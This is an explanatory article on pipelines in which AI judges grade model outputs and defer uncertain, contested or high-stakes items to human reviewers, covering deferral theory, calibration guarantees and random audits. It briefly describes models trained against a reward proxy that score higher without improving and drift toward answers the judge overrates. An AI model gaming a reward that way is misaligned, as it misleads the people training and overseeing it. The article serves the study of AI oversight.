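# Hybrid AI and human judging: sending uncertain or contested cases from AI judges to people

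## How a pipeline of AI judges and human reviewers works

In hybrid AI and human judging, a language model (the AI judge) grades most of an AI system's outputs, and human reviewers grade those that look uncertain, disputed or important. Developers use the grades to compare models and to train new ones. Hybrid judging costs far less than having people grade everything, but reviewers who rule carefully on every case they receive may still know nothing about the much larger number they never see. The central question is whether reviewers still oversee the model in training, or only rule on the cases the AI selects for them.

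### Training a model on human preferences

The pipelines grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique used to train ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers teach a language model to answer questions. Second, they collect human judgements of its answers and train another model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

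Human reviewers usually give a preference label, which means they read a prompt and two answers and mark the better one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label is only relative, so if both answers are wrong, the "chosen" one is just less wrong than the other.

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out the usual way to turn such labels into a score. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

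P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring one about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it gives to the choices people made. The reward model is still a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained too hard against it can score higher without getting better.

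### From human labels to AI labels

Even in plain RLHF, then, a model does the grading during training, and people supply the examples it learns from. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used a language model to supply some of those examples too. People still labelled which answers were more helpful, but the model judged harmlessness by applying 16 short principles that the researchers wrote. Under one principle, it picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each comparison, the model received a conversation, two responses marked A and B, and one principle drawn at random. The researchers used the probability it gave to each letter as the label, so a 70% probability for A was recorded as 0.7 instead of being rounded up to 1. They then trained one reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons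 and 135,296 human ones.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained for harmlessness on human labels. Part of that margin may come from a change in instructions, since the crowdworkers in the test were told to favour answers that explained a refusal, whereas the earlier labellers had tended to reward evasive answers.

In the same experiment, the model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when it answered at once, meaning that they roughly matched how often it was right. When it first reasoned step by step, the probabilities were nearly 0 or 1 and no longer matched its accuracy. Bai and colleagues therefore forced every label produced this way into the range from 40% to 60%. They also warned that this kind of supervision automates decisions and quite possibly obscures them.

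They divided the work by subject, with people judging helpfulness and the model judging harmlessness, and did not route individual items between them. Lower costs then led to wider use of AI feedback. In his course slides *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert describes AI feedback as the eventual default and puts the cost of a human preference label at $1 to $10 or more, compared with less than a cent for an AI label. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a cost of about $12 per 1,000 judgements for GPT-6 at a low reasoning setting. At those rates, a million comparisons would cost about $12,000 from the model and at least $1 million from people.

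The argument for keeping some human labellers is that people and AI judges make different kinds of errors. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is biased but has little noise. Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels. A consistent bias, such as the known tendency of language models to favour text they wrote themselves, passes into the reward model however many labels developers buy. Leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though they do not disclose the balance of human and AI labels behind their latest models.

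### The overseer and its stand-in

Whoever makes the labels, they are meant to capture somebody's approval. Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training AI from human feedback, made this idea concrete in 2014 with the approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent instead picks the action that best brings about a stated outcome, and a small mistake in stating that outcome can lead it to act against its owners. Christiano expected mistakes about approval to do less damage, since an overseer who rated carelessly would get a careless agent rather than a hostile one. However, the agent's decisions are only as good as the overseer's ability to recognise a good decision, and some actions may earn high ratings because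 the overseer misunderstands them.

That definition depends heavily on the words "at length", and nobody can consider a million chatbot answers at length. A preference label records one person's choice under working conditions, and an AI judge's verdict predicts such a choice, or how a written rule would apply. The AI judge is therefore a stand-in for the overseer. Training teaches the system to produce answers the judge approves, even where the overseer would disagree with the judge on reflection.

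Christiano's proposal also included a small, early version of the hybrid pipeline. He had written software that chose between two calculation methods, and he suggested labelling some examples by hand, training a model to predict his choice, and letting that model pick a method or ask him for more labels. An agent that is unsure can always consult the overseer, who will usually approve of that. The weakness is that the agent consults the overseer only when its own estimate is uncertain.

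### One item, from verdict to training

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a common painkiller is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot produces two answers. One is long and reassuring, while the other is short and tells the user to check with a pharmacist first. The question and the two answers form one item.

The AI judge receives the item and a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer. It then returns a verdict, for example that the long answer is better.

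Next, the pipeline estimates how far to trust that verdict. It can use the probability the model gave to its choice, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found that both methods overstated how often people would agree with the verdict, even with GPT-4 as the judge. They instead simulate a panel of annotators by showing the model a few past choices by one human annotator, asking for a verdict, repeating this with examples from other annotators, and averaging the probabilities. If five runs give the long answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the confidence in that answer is 0.64.

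The routing rule compares this figure with a confidence threshold. If the figure is at or above the threshold, the verdict stands without human review and the item is called an accepted item. Otherwise it is a deferred item and goes to a person. With a threshold of 0.8, the painkiller question is deferred. Coverage is the share of all items that the pipeline accepts. Raising the threshold generally makes the accepted verdicts more accurate but lowers coverage.

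Some pipelines defer doubtful items only to other AI judges. Jung and colleagues pass a doubtful item to a stronger and more expensive model, and if no model in the chain is confident enough, the item gets no verdict. The pipeline in *JEV-as-a-Judge* also escalates to a stronger AI judge, whose decision is final. In a hybrid pipeline, deferred items eventually reach a human reviewer.

Review procedures vary a good deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict protocol from a Skywork AI project that started from 40 million preference pairs. Reviewers had to use a search engine to check factual claims and could consult language models, but they had to make the choice themselves and were responsible for it. Under those rules, a reviewer would look up the drug interaction and might well overturn the AI judge's decision and choose the short answer. Such a label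 counts as human even though an AI may have helped to make it. It can also be wrong, because people answer differently in different contexts and may disagree with their own earlier answers on hard questions.

At a minimum, the human label then joins the accepted AI verdicts in the reward model's training data, as one comparison among very many. Liu and colleagues also used the human-verified pairs to choose between versions of the reward model and to find its weak spots. When the reward model got such a pair wrong, they fetched up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for AI judges to label. They fetched fewer when it was right and confident. They also put similar human-labelled pairs into the AI judges' instructions as worked examples, so a single human verdict could influence many AI ones.

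### Three grounds for sending an item to a person

The most common reason to send an item to a person is that the AI judge has low confidence, as in the painkiller example. That alone is an incomplete reason to pay a reviewer, because an item that is hard for the AI judge may be hard for the reviewer too. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "hybridization" for combining the judgements of people and AI raters who work separately, according to a prediction of which will rate a given item better. On this view, the pipeline needs to estimate the difference between how well the person and the AI would rate the item. The AI's confidence is one possible basis for that estimate, but it covers only the AI's side of the comparison.

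A developer can also defer an item when several AI judges, or repeated runs of one judge, give different verdicts. Whether a reviewer can settle the item depends on the cause of the disagreement. If the AI judges split because they lack a fact, a reviewer with a search engine can find it. But when people disagree because they want different things from an answer, one reviewer's verdict records only one side of the dispute, and the developer has to make a policy choice. Uncertain and contested items overlap in practice. Jung and colleagues report that the items on which their method withheld a verdict were largely ones that people also found subjective.

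High stakes can justify human review even when the AI judge is confident and its verdicts agree. A 2% chance of approving a dangerous dose may deserve more attention than a 40% chance of picking the weaker of two limericks. But the pipeline needs a way to recognise high-stakes items, and if a model does the sorting, it can miss a dangerous question for the same reasons that an AI judge can misjudge the answer.

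### Where else people can act

Labelling deferred items is only one of the jobs open to people, and possibly not the most powerful.

Whoever writes the rubric affects every item, including accepted ones. Bai and colleagues noticed that overtrained models had become harsh and added stock reassurance to their answers, so the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Developers can also have a language model write the rubrics. Lambert describes a now popular practice in which a model writes a separate rubric for each prompt, while people write the instructions for writing rubrics.

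People can also set the threshold, deciding how much error to accept in exchange for coverage. To set it well, they need a calibration set, a sample of human-labeled items used to measure how often the AI judge is right at each level of confidence. Jung and colleagues used 500 such items to derive a formal guarantee. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) includes a test that skipped this step and took GPT-4's confidence at face value, with a target of 85% agreement with people. On two of the four datasets, no run met the target.

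Finally, people can check accepted items. A random audit selects these items regardless of the AI judge's confidence. A randomly drawn calibration set allows a similar check once, before the pipeline starts work, while an audit can continue as the items and models change.

### Three questions about oversight

These jobs can exist in name and still give people little control. Three questions help to tell.

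*Can reviewers see items the AI did not send them?* If the routing rule shows them only deferred items, they cannot catch errors in the verdicts the pipeline accepts, however well they judge. Suppose a pipeline handles a million items and accepts the AI's verdict on 90% of them, and 3% of those verdicts are wrong. Reviewers could rule perfectly on all 100,000 deferred items, and the 27,000 wrong verdicts would still go into training.

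*Can reviewers find the AI's confident errors?* A confident error is a wrong verdict that the pipeline accepts because the AI judge's confidence is high. To find these errors, reviewers need permission to open accepted items and a method for searching them. Comparing the verdicts of several AI judges won't reveal an error if the judges share the same blind spot, because they will agree with one another. Reviewers must also recognise an error when they see it. Bridgers and colleagues worry that this is getting harder as AI systems take on tasks whose results people struggle to verify.

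A human reviewer's correction that replaces one label repairs one item, but one that leads developers to revise the rubric, the threshold or the AI judge's worked examples can alter thousands. The Skywork project had both strong and weak links between human verdicts and its models. Human-verified labels steered the early rounds, which gathered about a million pairs. The team also kept a separate human-labelled set as a check, but the pipeline continued regardless of the results. A later stage processed tens of millions of pairs without human annotation and kept, without relabelling, those on which the reward model was confident. Human judgement affected that stage only through models that had already learned from it.

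## What the theory of deferral guarantees

A routing rule determines, for each item, whether a human verdict is worth paying for. C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1957 and 1970, in work on machines that read printed characters. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates it for modern systems. A classifier should decline to answer when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of declining, which in a hybrid pipeline is the cost of a human review.

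### Stakes, budgets and the threshold

Write p for the probability that the AI judge's verdict is right, L for the cost of a wrong verdict and c for the cost of a review. Letting the verdict stand costs (1 − p) × L on average. Chow's rule therefore defers the item when

(1 − p) × L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

The confidence threshold is 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the damage from a wrong verdict. Suppose a review costs $2. If a wrong verdict does $10 of damage, the threshold is 0.8, so the painkiller question, with its confidence of 0.64, goes to a person. The threshold rises to 0.98 if the damage is $100 and to 0.998 if it is $1,000. If the damage is only $4, the threshold falls to 0.5, and no item goes to a reviewer, because a judge choosing between two answers always has at least 50% confidence in the one it picks.

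A developer who applies one threshold to every case treats all errors as equally costly. If approving a dangerous dose costs $1,000, a 2% chance of doing so has an expected cost of $20, which easily justifies a $2 review. A 40% chance of picking the weaker limerick has an expected cost of only 40 cents if that error costs $1, which is less than the cost of the review.

Many developers cannot put a price on a wrong verdict. They can instead fix the number of reviews they will pay for and minimize errors, or fix an error rate and minimize reviews. Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule in both cases is a single cut-off on expected error, and that only the position of the cut-off differs. In 1957, Chow had already found the optimal rule for a fixed number of reviews, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019).

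Suppose an AI judge evaluates 1,000 items with equal stakes. Its confidence is below 0.7 on 100 items, between 0.7 and 0.8 on 100, between 0.8 and 0.9 on 200, and above 0.9 on 600. A budget of 100 reviews puts the threshold at 0.7, 200 reviews at 0.8, and 400 reviews at 0.9. Each budget implies a ratio between the burden of a review and the harm of an error. A team that stops at 0.7 is acting as if the burden of a review were 30% of the harm of an error, whether or not anyone on the team believes that. If management halves the budget, the threshold drops even though errors are as harmful as before.

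A target error rate applies to the average over accepted verdicts, so the best rule may accept some verdicts that are individually riskier than the target. With a 10% target, it may accept a verdict that has a 20% chance of being wrong, as long as enough others have a 5% chance.

All of this assumes that p is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. This problem affects AI judges, whose confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy.

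### Comparing the judge with the reviewer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every deferral. This suits a reviewer who is equally reliable on every item, but few people are. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer, in which the model accounts for the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses. They proved that the fixed-penalty approach is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every item.

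Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on a form of the cancer without pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting this form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Conversely, it may be better to send a case to a doctor who can order more tests, even when the model is fairly confident. Madras and colleagues add that if a reviewer is biased against a group of people, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases.

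Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises the combined error of model and expert. The model should defer when its chance of being right on an item is no higher than the expert's chance on the same item. They also allow for a fee for consulting the expert. If h is the reviewer's chance of being right, adding the stakes and the fee gives

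defer when (h − p) × L > c.

Setting h to 1, for a reviewer who never errs, gives Chow's rule. In the painkiller question, p is 0.64, an error costs $10 and a review costs $2, so the reviewer has to be right more than 84% of the time to be worth consulting. A reviewer with a search engine and a 95% chance of finding the right answer reduces the expected cost of errors by $3.10, which is more than the $2 review. A reviewer in a hurry, with a 75% chance, reduces it by only $1.10, so the pipeline should keep the AI's verdict. Chow's rule would have deferred the question to either reviewer.

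Estimating h takes data. Mozannar and Sontag train a model on examples that each include the correct answer and the expert's decision. They add "defer" to the model's possible outputs. Training always rewards the correct answer, but rewards deferring only on examples the expert got right. They prove that a model that fully minimises this training loss follows the optimal rule.

The examples are a random sample of all the items. A record of past deferrals would not serve the same purpose, because it contains no human decisions on the items the AI decided itself. Learning where people do better than the AI therefore requires having people judge some items on which the AI seemed to need no help.

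Mozannar and Sontag also explain why it can be a mistake to train the model first and add the routing rule afterwards. In their example, the data contains two groups. A simple model can fit the smaller group but not both, and the expert handles the larger group perfectly. A model trained alone on both groups may fit neither. If the model and the routing rule are trained together, the model can specialise in the smaller group and the rule can send the rest to the expert. Developers who use a ready-made language model as their judge lose this advantage because they can adapt only the routing.

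### When the hybrid beats the AI alone

The accuracy of the whole pipeline follows from who decides each item. Let C be coverage, the share of items that keep the AI's verdict. Then

hybrid accuracy = C × (AI accuracy on accepted items) + (1 − C) × (human accuracy on deferred items).

An AI working alone would decide the deferred items too:

AI-only accuracy = C × (AI accuracy on accepted items) + (1 − C) × (AI accuracy on deferred items).

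Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

gain = (1 − C) × (human accuracy − AI accuracy, both on deferred items).

The hybrid is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when people are more accurate than the AI on the items it defers, regardless of their accuracy on items in general. Suppose coverage is 90%, the AI is right on 97% of accepted items and 60% of deferred ones, and reviewers are right on 80% of the deferred ones. The AI alone scores 93.3% and the hybrid 95.3%. If the deferred items are so hard that reviewers are right on only 55% of them, the hybrid scores 92.8%, and the developer pays for review but gets less accurate labels than the AI alone would have produced.

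The same subtraction shows that the hybrid is more accurate than people working alone only if the AI is more accurate than they are on the accepted items. Meeting both conditions gives complementarity, where people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. In the example, reviewers who would get 95% of the accepted items right would score 93.5% alone, which is less than the hybrid scores. If they would get 99% of those items right, they would score 97.1% alone, and the only reason to use the hybrid would be cost.

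Even perfect reviewers would raise the example pipeline's accuracy only to 97.3%, because they never see the errors among accepted items. A guarantee about accepted items is therefore valuable.

### How *Trust or Escalate* bounds the error on accepted items

Jung and colleagues set out to give such a guarantee for AI judges that compare pairs of answers. The developer chooses two numbers. The risk tolerance α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people among accepted items. The error level δ is the acceptable chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold that breaks this limit. The method looks for a confidence threshold λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

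P(verdict matches the human majority, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

To test a candidate threshold λ, the developer runs the judge on the calibration set and counts the accepted items and the disagreements among them. The observed disagreement rate could be low by luck, so Jung and colleagues compute an upper bound, the highest true rate that would still produce so few disagreements with probability at least δ. With δ = 0.1, a 10% target and an observed rate of 8%, the bound is about 13% if the judge accepted 100 items, so the threshold fails. If the judge accepted 500, the bound is 9.8% and the threshold passes. Even with no disagreements, the judge must accept at least 22 items for the threshold to pass.

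Another problem is that a developer who tries 50 thresholds and keeps the one with the highest coverage may pick an unsafe one that passed by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, requires stronger evidence for each threshold as the number of thresholds grows, which can be too strict. Jung and colleagues instead use fixed-sequence testing. They start from a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, lower it step by step until one fails, and keep the last one that passed. This procedure can end on an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes by mistake. The chance of that is at most δ, so the procedure needs no separate correction for the number of thresholds.

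The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence measure, but coverage falls because the threshold must rise until few items pass. Jung and colleagues therefore use Simulated Annotators, the simulated panel from the painkiller example. In the main experiments, the model saw five examples from each of five annotators. They evaluated the method by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the rate of agreement with people. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, the error for GPT-4-turbo was 0.196 with the model's own probabilities, 0.194 when it stated its confidence as a number, and 0.039 with Simulated Annotators. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the error fell from 0.306 to 0.103.

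Most of the gain does not come from imitating real people, despite what the name suggests. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the example pairs but assigned the annotators' choices at random, and GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on TL;DR still fell to 0.079. About three quarters of the improvement therefore remained without any information about human preferences, and real choices helped with the rest.

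The last component is a cascade of three models. Mistral-7B judges first, GPT-3.5-turbo judges the items on which Mistral-7B's confidence is too low, and GPT-4-turbo judges the items that remain. The developer calibrates each model's threshold only on the calibration items that the earlier models deferred, and allows each threshold a chance of at most δ/3 of being unsafe. The chance that any of the three is unsafe is then at most δ, so the guarantee covers the whole cascade.

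On TL;DR, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement with δ = 0.1 and repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time with a new calibration set of 500 items.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, accepting confidence of 0.9 or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold fitted to the calibration set with no safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
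| Full cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The simple cut-off at 0.9 would be correct if the judge's confidence were accurate, but it failed more often than it succeeded. Fitting the threshold to the calibration set gave roughly the same coverage as the full method but missed the target in about half the runs, as expected for a threshold set right at the limit. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs, in line with the theoretical requirement of 90%.

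On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the target was 85%. The cascade covered 63.2% of items and met the target in 91.0% of runs, while the simple cut-off met it in 0.1%. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item, but with one annotator it cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still covered 60.9% of items.

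### One million pairs

Jung and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a developer who has one million pairs of answers to judge, too many for people. At the TL;DR rates, the cascade would accept about 557,000 pairs and leave about 443,000 without a verdict. Up to about 55,700 of the accepted verdicts could differ from the human majority without breaking the guarantee. The number could be higher in about one calibration in ten.

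Sending the remainder to people would turn the cascade into a hybrid pipeline. At the $1 to $10 that Lambert gives for a human preference label, the reviews would cost between $443,000 and $4.4 million, so the method would still need a great deal of the human labelling it was meant to replace. If the reviewers always matched the majority view, the formula for hybrid accuracy guarantees at least 94.4% agreement overall. The remaining disagreements, at most 5.6% of all cases, would be among the verdicts accepted without human review.

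Developers can choose other points on this curve. A lower target sends fewer pairs to people but permits more unseen disagreements, and a higher target does the reverse. The mathematics makes this tradeoff explicit, but whoever sets α has to decide which point is right.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 10% limit applies to the average error rate over all accepted items, not to the rate for any particular kind of item. Suppose questions about medicines make up 5% of the accepted pairs, or about 28,000. The judge could be wrong on every one of them and the pipeline could still meet its target, as long as the error rate on everything else stayed near 5%. A model trained on those labels would learn consistently bad medical advice even though the guarantee held. A developer can calibrate separately for each subject, but this requires knowing in advance which subjects matter and having enough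 labelled examples in each.

The guarantee also covers only agreement with the majority view. Where several annotators labelled an item, Jung and colleagues keep only the most common choice, so a 3–2 split counts the same as a unanimous vote. Withholding verdicts on subjective items removes only some of these disputes. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on accepted items and 82% on withheld ones, and the paper shows an accepted pair of summaries on which only 60% of annotators agreed. A verdict that matches the majority on that pair counts as correct, and the label doesn't record the minority's reasons. The majority view of a few paid annotators can also differ from what the overseer would approve after careful thought. If most annotators fall for a confident but false answer, a judge that makes the same mistake still meets the guarantee.

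The proof also assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration set. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline an item. The item may fall in a region where the model cannot work out the right answer, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A confidence score can reveal the first problem but may miss the second, because models often extrapolate badly to unfamiliar items and their confidence does not necessarily fall when they do.

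Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and then judging answers from others. At the 85% target, coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%, and 91.0% of runs still met the target. This is reassuring for new chatbots answering similar questions from similar users. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model in training changes its answers to earn higher scores. After enough training, its outputs may no longer resemble the calibration set, and they will have shifted towards answers the judge overrates. A guarantee calibrated before training does not cover these new outputs, though a developer could recalibrate at intervals on fresh human labels.

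Finally, this cascade escalates only to stronger models, so people have no role once calibration is over. Before then, people supply the calibration labels and the example choices, and the developer picks α and δ. The theorem bounds how often accepted verdicts differ from a human majority, which is useful to an overseer, but the overseer can't use it to find which verdicts differ.

### Higher coverage from the same labels

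Two later methods reduce the number of items without a verdict. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses position bias, the tendency of AI judges to favour an answer because of where it appears. It asks the judge about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averages the two probabilities given to each answer. Averages near 0.5 produce the highest uncertainty score. If answer A gets 0.95 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second, the average is 0.60 and the judge counts as uncertain. Either order alone would have suggested a fairly confident verdict, but the two verdicts would have contradicted each other.

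In most of their tests, this score separated right from wrong verdicts better than Simulated Annotators did, and it used two queries instead of five. They measured separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a 14-billion-parameter model on MT-Bench, a set of human-judged chatbot answers, separation was 0.78 with this score and 0.60 with Simulated Annotators.

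Badshah and colleagues also set the threshold less cautiously. With a 10% target, each correct accepted item in the calibration set adds 0.1 to a score and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. They choose the loosest threshold at which the score is at least 1. If the judge accepts 500 calibration items, this rule allows 49 errors, whereas the upper bound in *Trust or Escalate* allows about 40 at δ = 0.1. The looser rule guarantees only that the error rate stays within the target on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, while Jung and colleagues limit the chance that the developer's actual calibration set gives a threshold with an error rate above the target. In the *SCOPE* experiments the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for a 10% target, so many individual runs presumably went over it.

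Coverage at that target varied widely with the judge and the task, from 24.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model on MT-Bench to 98.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. The method needs access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Badshah and colleagues warn that new kinds of prompts, or strategic behaviour by the models under evaluation, could weaken the guarantee.

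*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), by the same team, covers factual questions. The judge decides whether a single answer is correct, and some of its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that a search could supply. When the judge is uncertain, the system fetches three web results and runs the judge again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. At a 20% error target, this raised one judge's coverage from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Stricter targets remained difficult. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, no judge accepted more than 2% of one model's answers at a 5% target.

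Search made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, and the second threshold is meant to catch verdicts that remain doubtful. Because the web changes, the researchers repeated the searches for two datasets about three months later. Many of the pages were different, but the error rate stayed within the target at the old thresholds.

In a hybrid pipeline, giving the AI judge web search would reduce the work left for human reviewers. A person with a search engine has a clear advantage over an AI judge that lacks a fact, but much less of one over a judge that has already looked it up. People would receive fewer and probably harder items, so their accuracy on deferred items could fall even as the pipeline as a whole improved.

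These results are limited as evidence about human oversight because no people in the study reviewed the remaining doubtful items that the system marked for human review. In the main experiments, even the labels used to calibrate and score the judge came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer. The formal guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. The researchers also report a more conservative version with a Bonferroni correction for that search.

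### A cascade that ends with a person

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, put a human expert at the end of the chain. Their system answers multiple-choice questions. A small model answers first, a larger one takes over when the small one's confidence is low, and the expert takes over when the system is too uncertain. They tune the thresholds to minimise

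P(wrong answer without referral) + λ_c × expected computing cost + λ_a × P(referral to the expert).

This is Chow's trade-off with an added penalty for computing. In the experiments λ_a was 0.1, so the penalty for a referral was a tenth of that for an error. The referral rule differs from Chow's because it depends on the spread of the estimated probability that an answer is right, not on the probability itself. If the larger model has a 50% chance of being right and the estimate has little spread, the rule keeps the model's answer, although the expected penalty for an error is five times the penalty for a referral.

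With Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the cascade had a lower total cost over 1,000 questions than either model alone on three of four datasets. The exception was MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions, where the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. A later version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds a broad test of general knowledge and reports better accuracy at lower cost in most cases. Fanconi and van der Schaar do not prove a guarantee like the one in *Trust or Escalate* and list guarantees as future work.

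The researchers idealise the expert in this system by assuming that he or she answers every referred question correctly. Under that assumption, referrals can only improve accuracy, and the problem of the doctor who is less accurate than the model does not arise.

The correct answers also feed back into the thresholds, so the expert has some influence over later routing. But the system gets this feedback only for questions it refers. For the answers it keeps, the tuning formula estimates how often the models are right from their own calibrated confidence. Only the 100 labelled examples used for calibration at the start test that confidence against the truth. If the larger model is confidently wrong about a drug, the system keeps the answer without referring the question to the expert and counts it as probably correct.

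## How random checks reveal errors the AI judge did not flag

To learn how often the AI judge's confident verdicts are wrong, a developer needs human labels on some of the items whose verdicts were accepted without human review. Labels on deferred items cannot be used to estimate this error rate, however many there are, because the routing rule chose those items based on the judge's confidence. Statisticians call this selection bias. The table shows two invented pipelines that each handle 10,000 items.

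| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred items | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong verdicts among deferred items | 300 | 300 |
| Accepted items | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong verdicts among accepted items | 90 | 900 |

Reviewers see only the deferred items, and in both pipelines they overturn 300 of 1,000 verdicts. Their records are therefore identical, even though pipeline B passes ten times as many unseen errors into training as the other pipeline. Applying the 30% error rate from the deferred items to the 9,000 accepted items would predict 2,700 errors, far more than either pipeline actually has.

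Deferred items can give a false impression of progress. If an update makes pipeline B's judge more confident but no more accurate, the judge defers fewer items and reviewers overturn fewer verdicts, because errors it would previously have deferred are now among the accepted items.

### How many items to check

A random audit gives every accepted item a known chance of review. In the simplest version, that chance is the same for every item. Checking 300 accepted items from each pipeline would turn up about 3 errors in pipeline A and 30 in pipeline B. The paper on RLTHF, a method for building training data with few human labels, reports a small check of confident labels.

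If a share r of the accepted verdicts is wrong, n random checks catch at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − r)^n.

The chance of finding at least one error reaches 95% when the number of random checks, n, is about 3/r, where r is the error rate. Finding an error that occurs in one item per hundred therefore takes about 300 checks, and finding one that occurs in one per thousand takes about 3,000. The same formula, with a 90% chance instead of 95%, gives the minimum of 22 accepted items in *Trust or Escalate*.

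A random audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. After 3,000 checks with no errors, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand. In a pipeline with 900,000 accepted items, that still allows for up to about 900 wrong verdicts.

Measuring an error rate takes more checks than catching one error. To estimate a rate of about 3% to within one percentage point, a developer needs about 1,100 checks, and halving that margin takes four times as many. These numbers barely depend on how many cases the pipeline handles, as long as the audit covers a small share of them.

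Two AI judges can agree and both be wrong, as an audit in *SciIntBench* (2026) shows. The paper tests whether language models respect research integrity norms when users frame requests to get round those norms. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged 21,600 responses and agreed on 96.3% of those where both gave a valid verdict. Three people then labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, 200 from each of five framings. GPT-5.5 matched their majority label on 90.8% of the valid cases and Claude on 91.5%.

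Each judge disagreed with people on about 9% of responses, but the judges disagreed with each other on less than 4%. If the sample was typical, both judges gave the same wrong verdict on at least 5% of responses, and a pipeline that sent people only the responses the judges disagreed on would have accepted all of these errors. Agreement was lowest on prompts with a covert framing, where the human annotators also agreed least with one another.

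### Checking doubtful items more often

Most verdicts reviewed in a uniform audit are correct. The developer can check doubtful items more often, as long as the error-rate calculation accounts for the uneven sampling. Suppose the developer of pipeline B reviews a random 10% of the 3,000 accepted items with the lowest confidence (300 items) and 2.5% of the other 6,000 (150 items). Reviewers find 66 errors in the first group and 6 in the second. The raw error rate is 72 out of 450, or 16%, which overstates the rate across all 9,000 items because the sample contains a disproportionate share of doubtful ones.

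Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. It divides each error by the item's chance of selection, so an error in the first group counts as 10 and one in the second counts as 40:

66 × 10 + 6 × 40 = 900 errors, or 10% of the 9,000 accepted items.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all possible samples. An error with selection chance π adds 1/π to the total if a reviewer checks it and nothing otherwise, so on average each error adds π × 1/π = 1. This fails when π is zero, because the item can never enter the sample and no weight can correct for that. In a hybrid pipeline without audits, π is zero for every accepted item.

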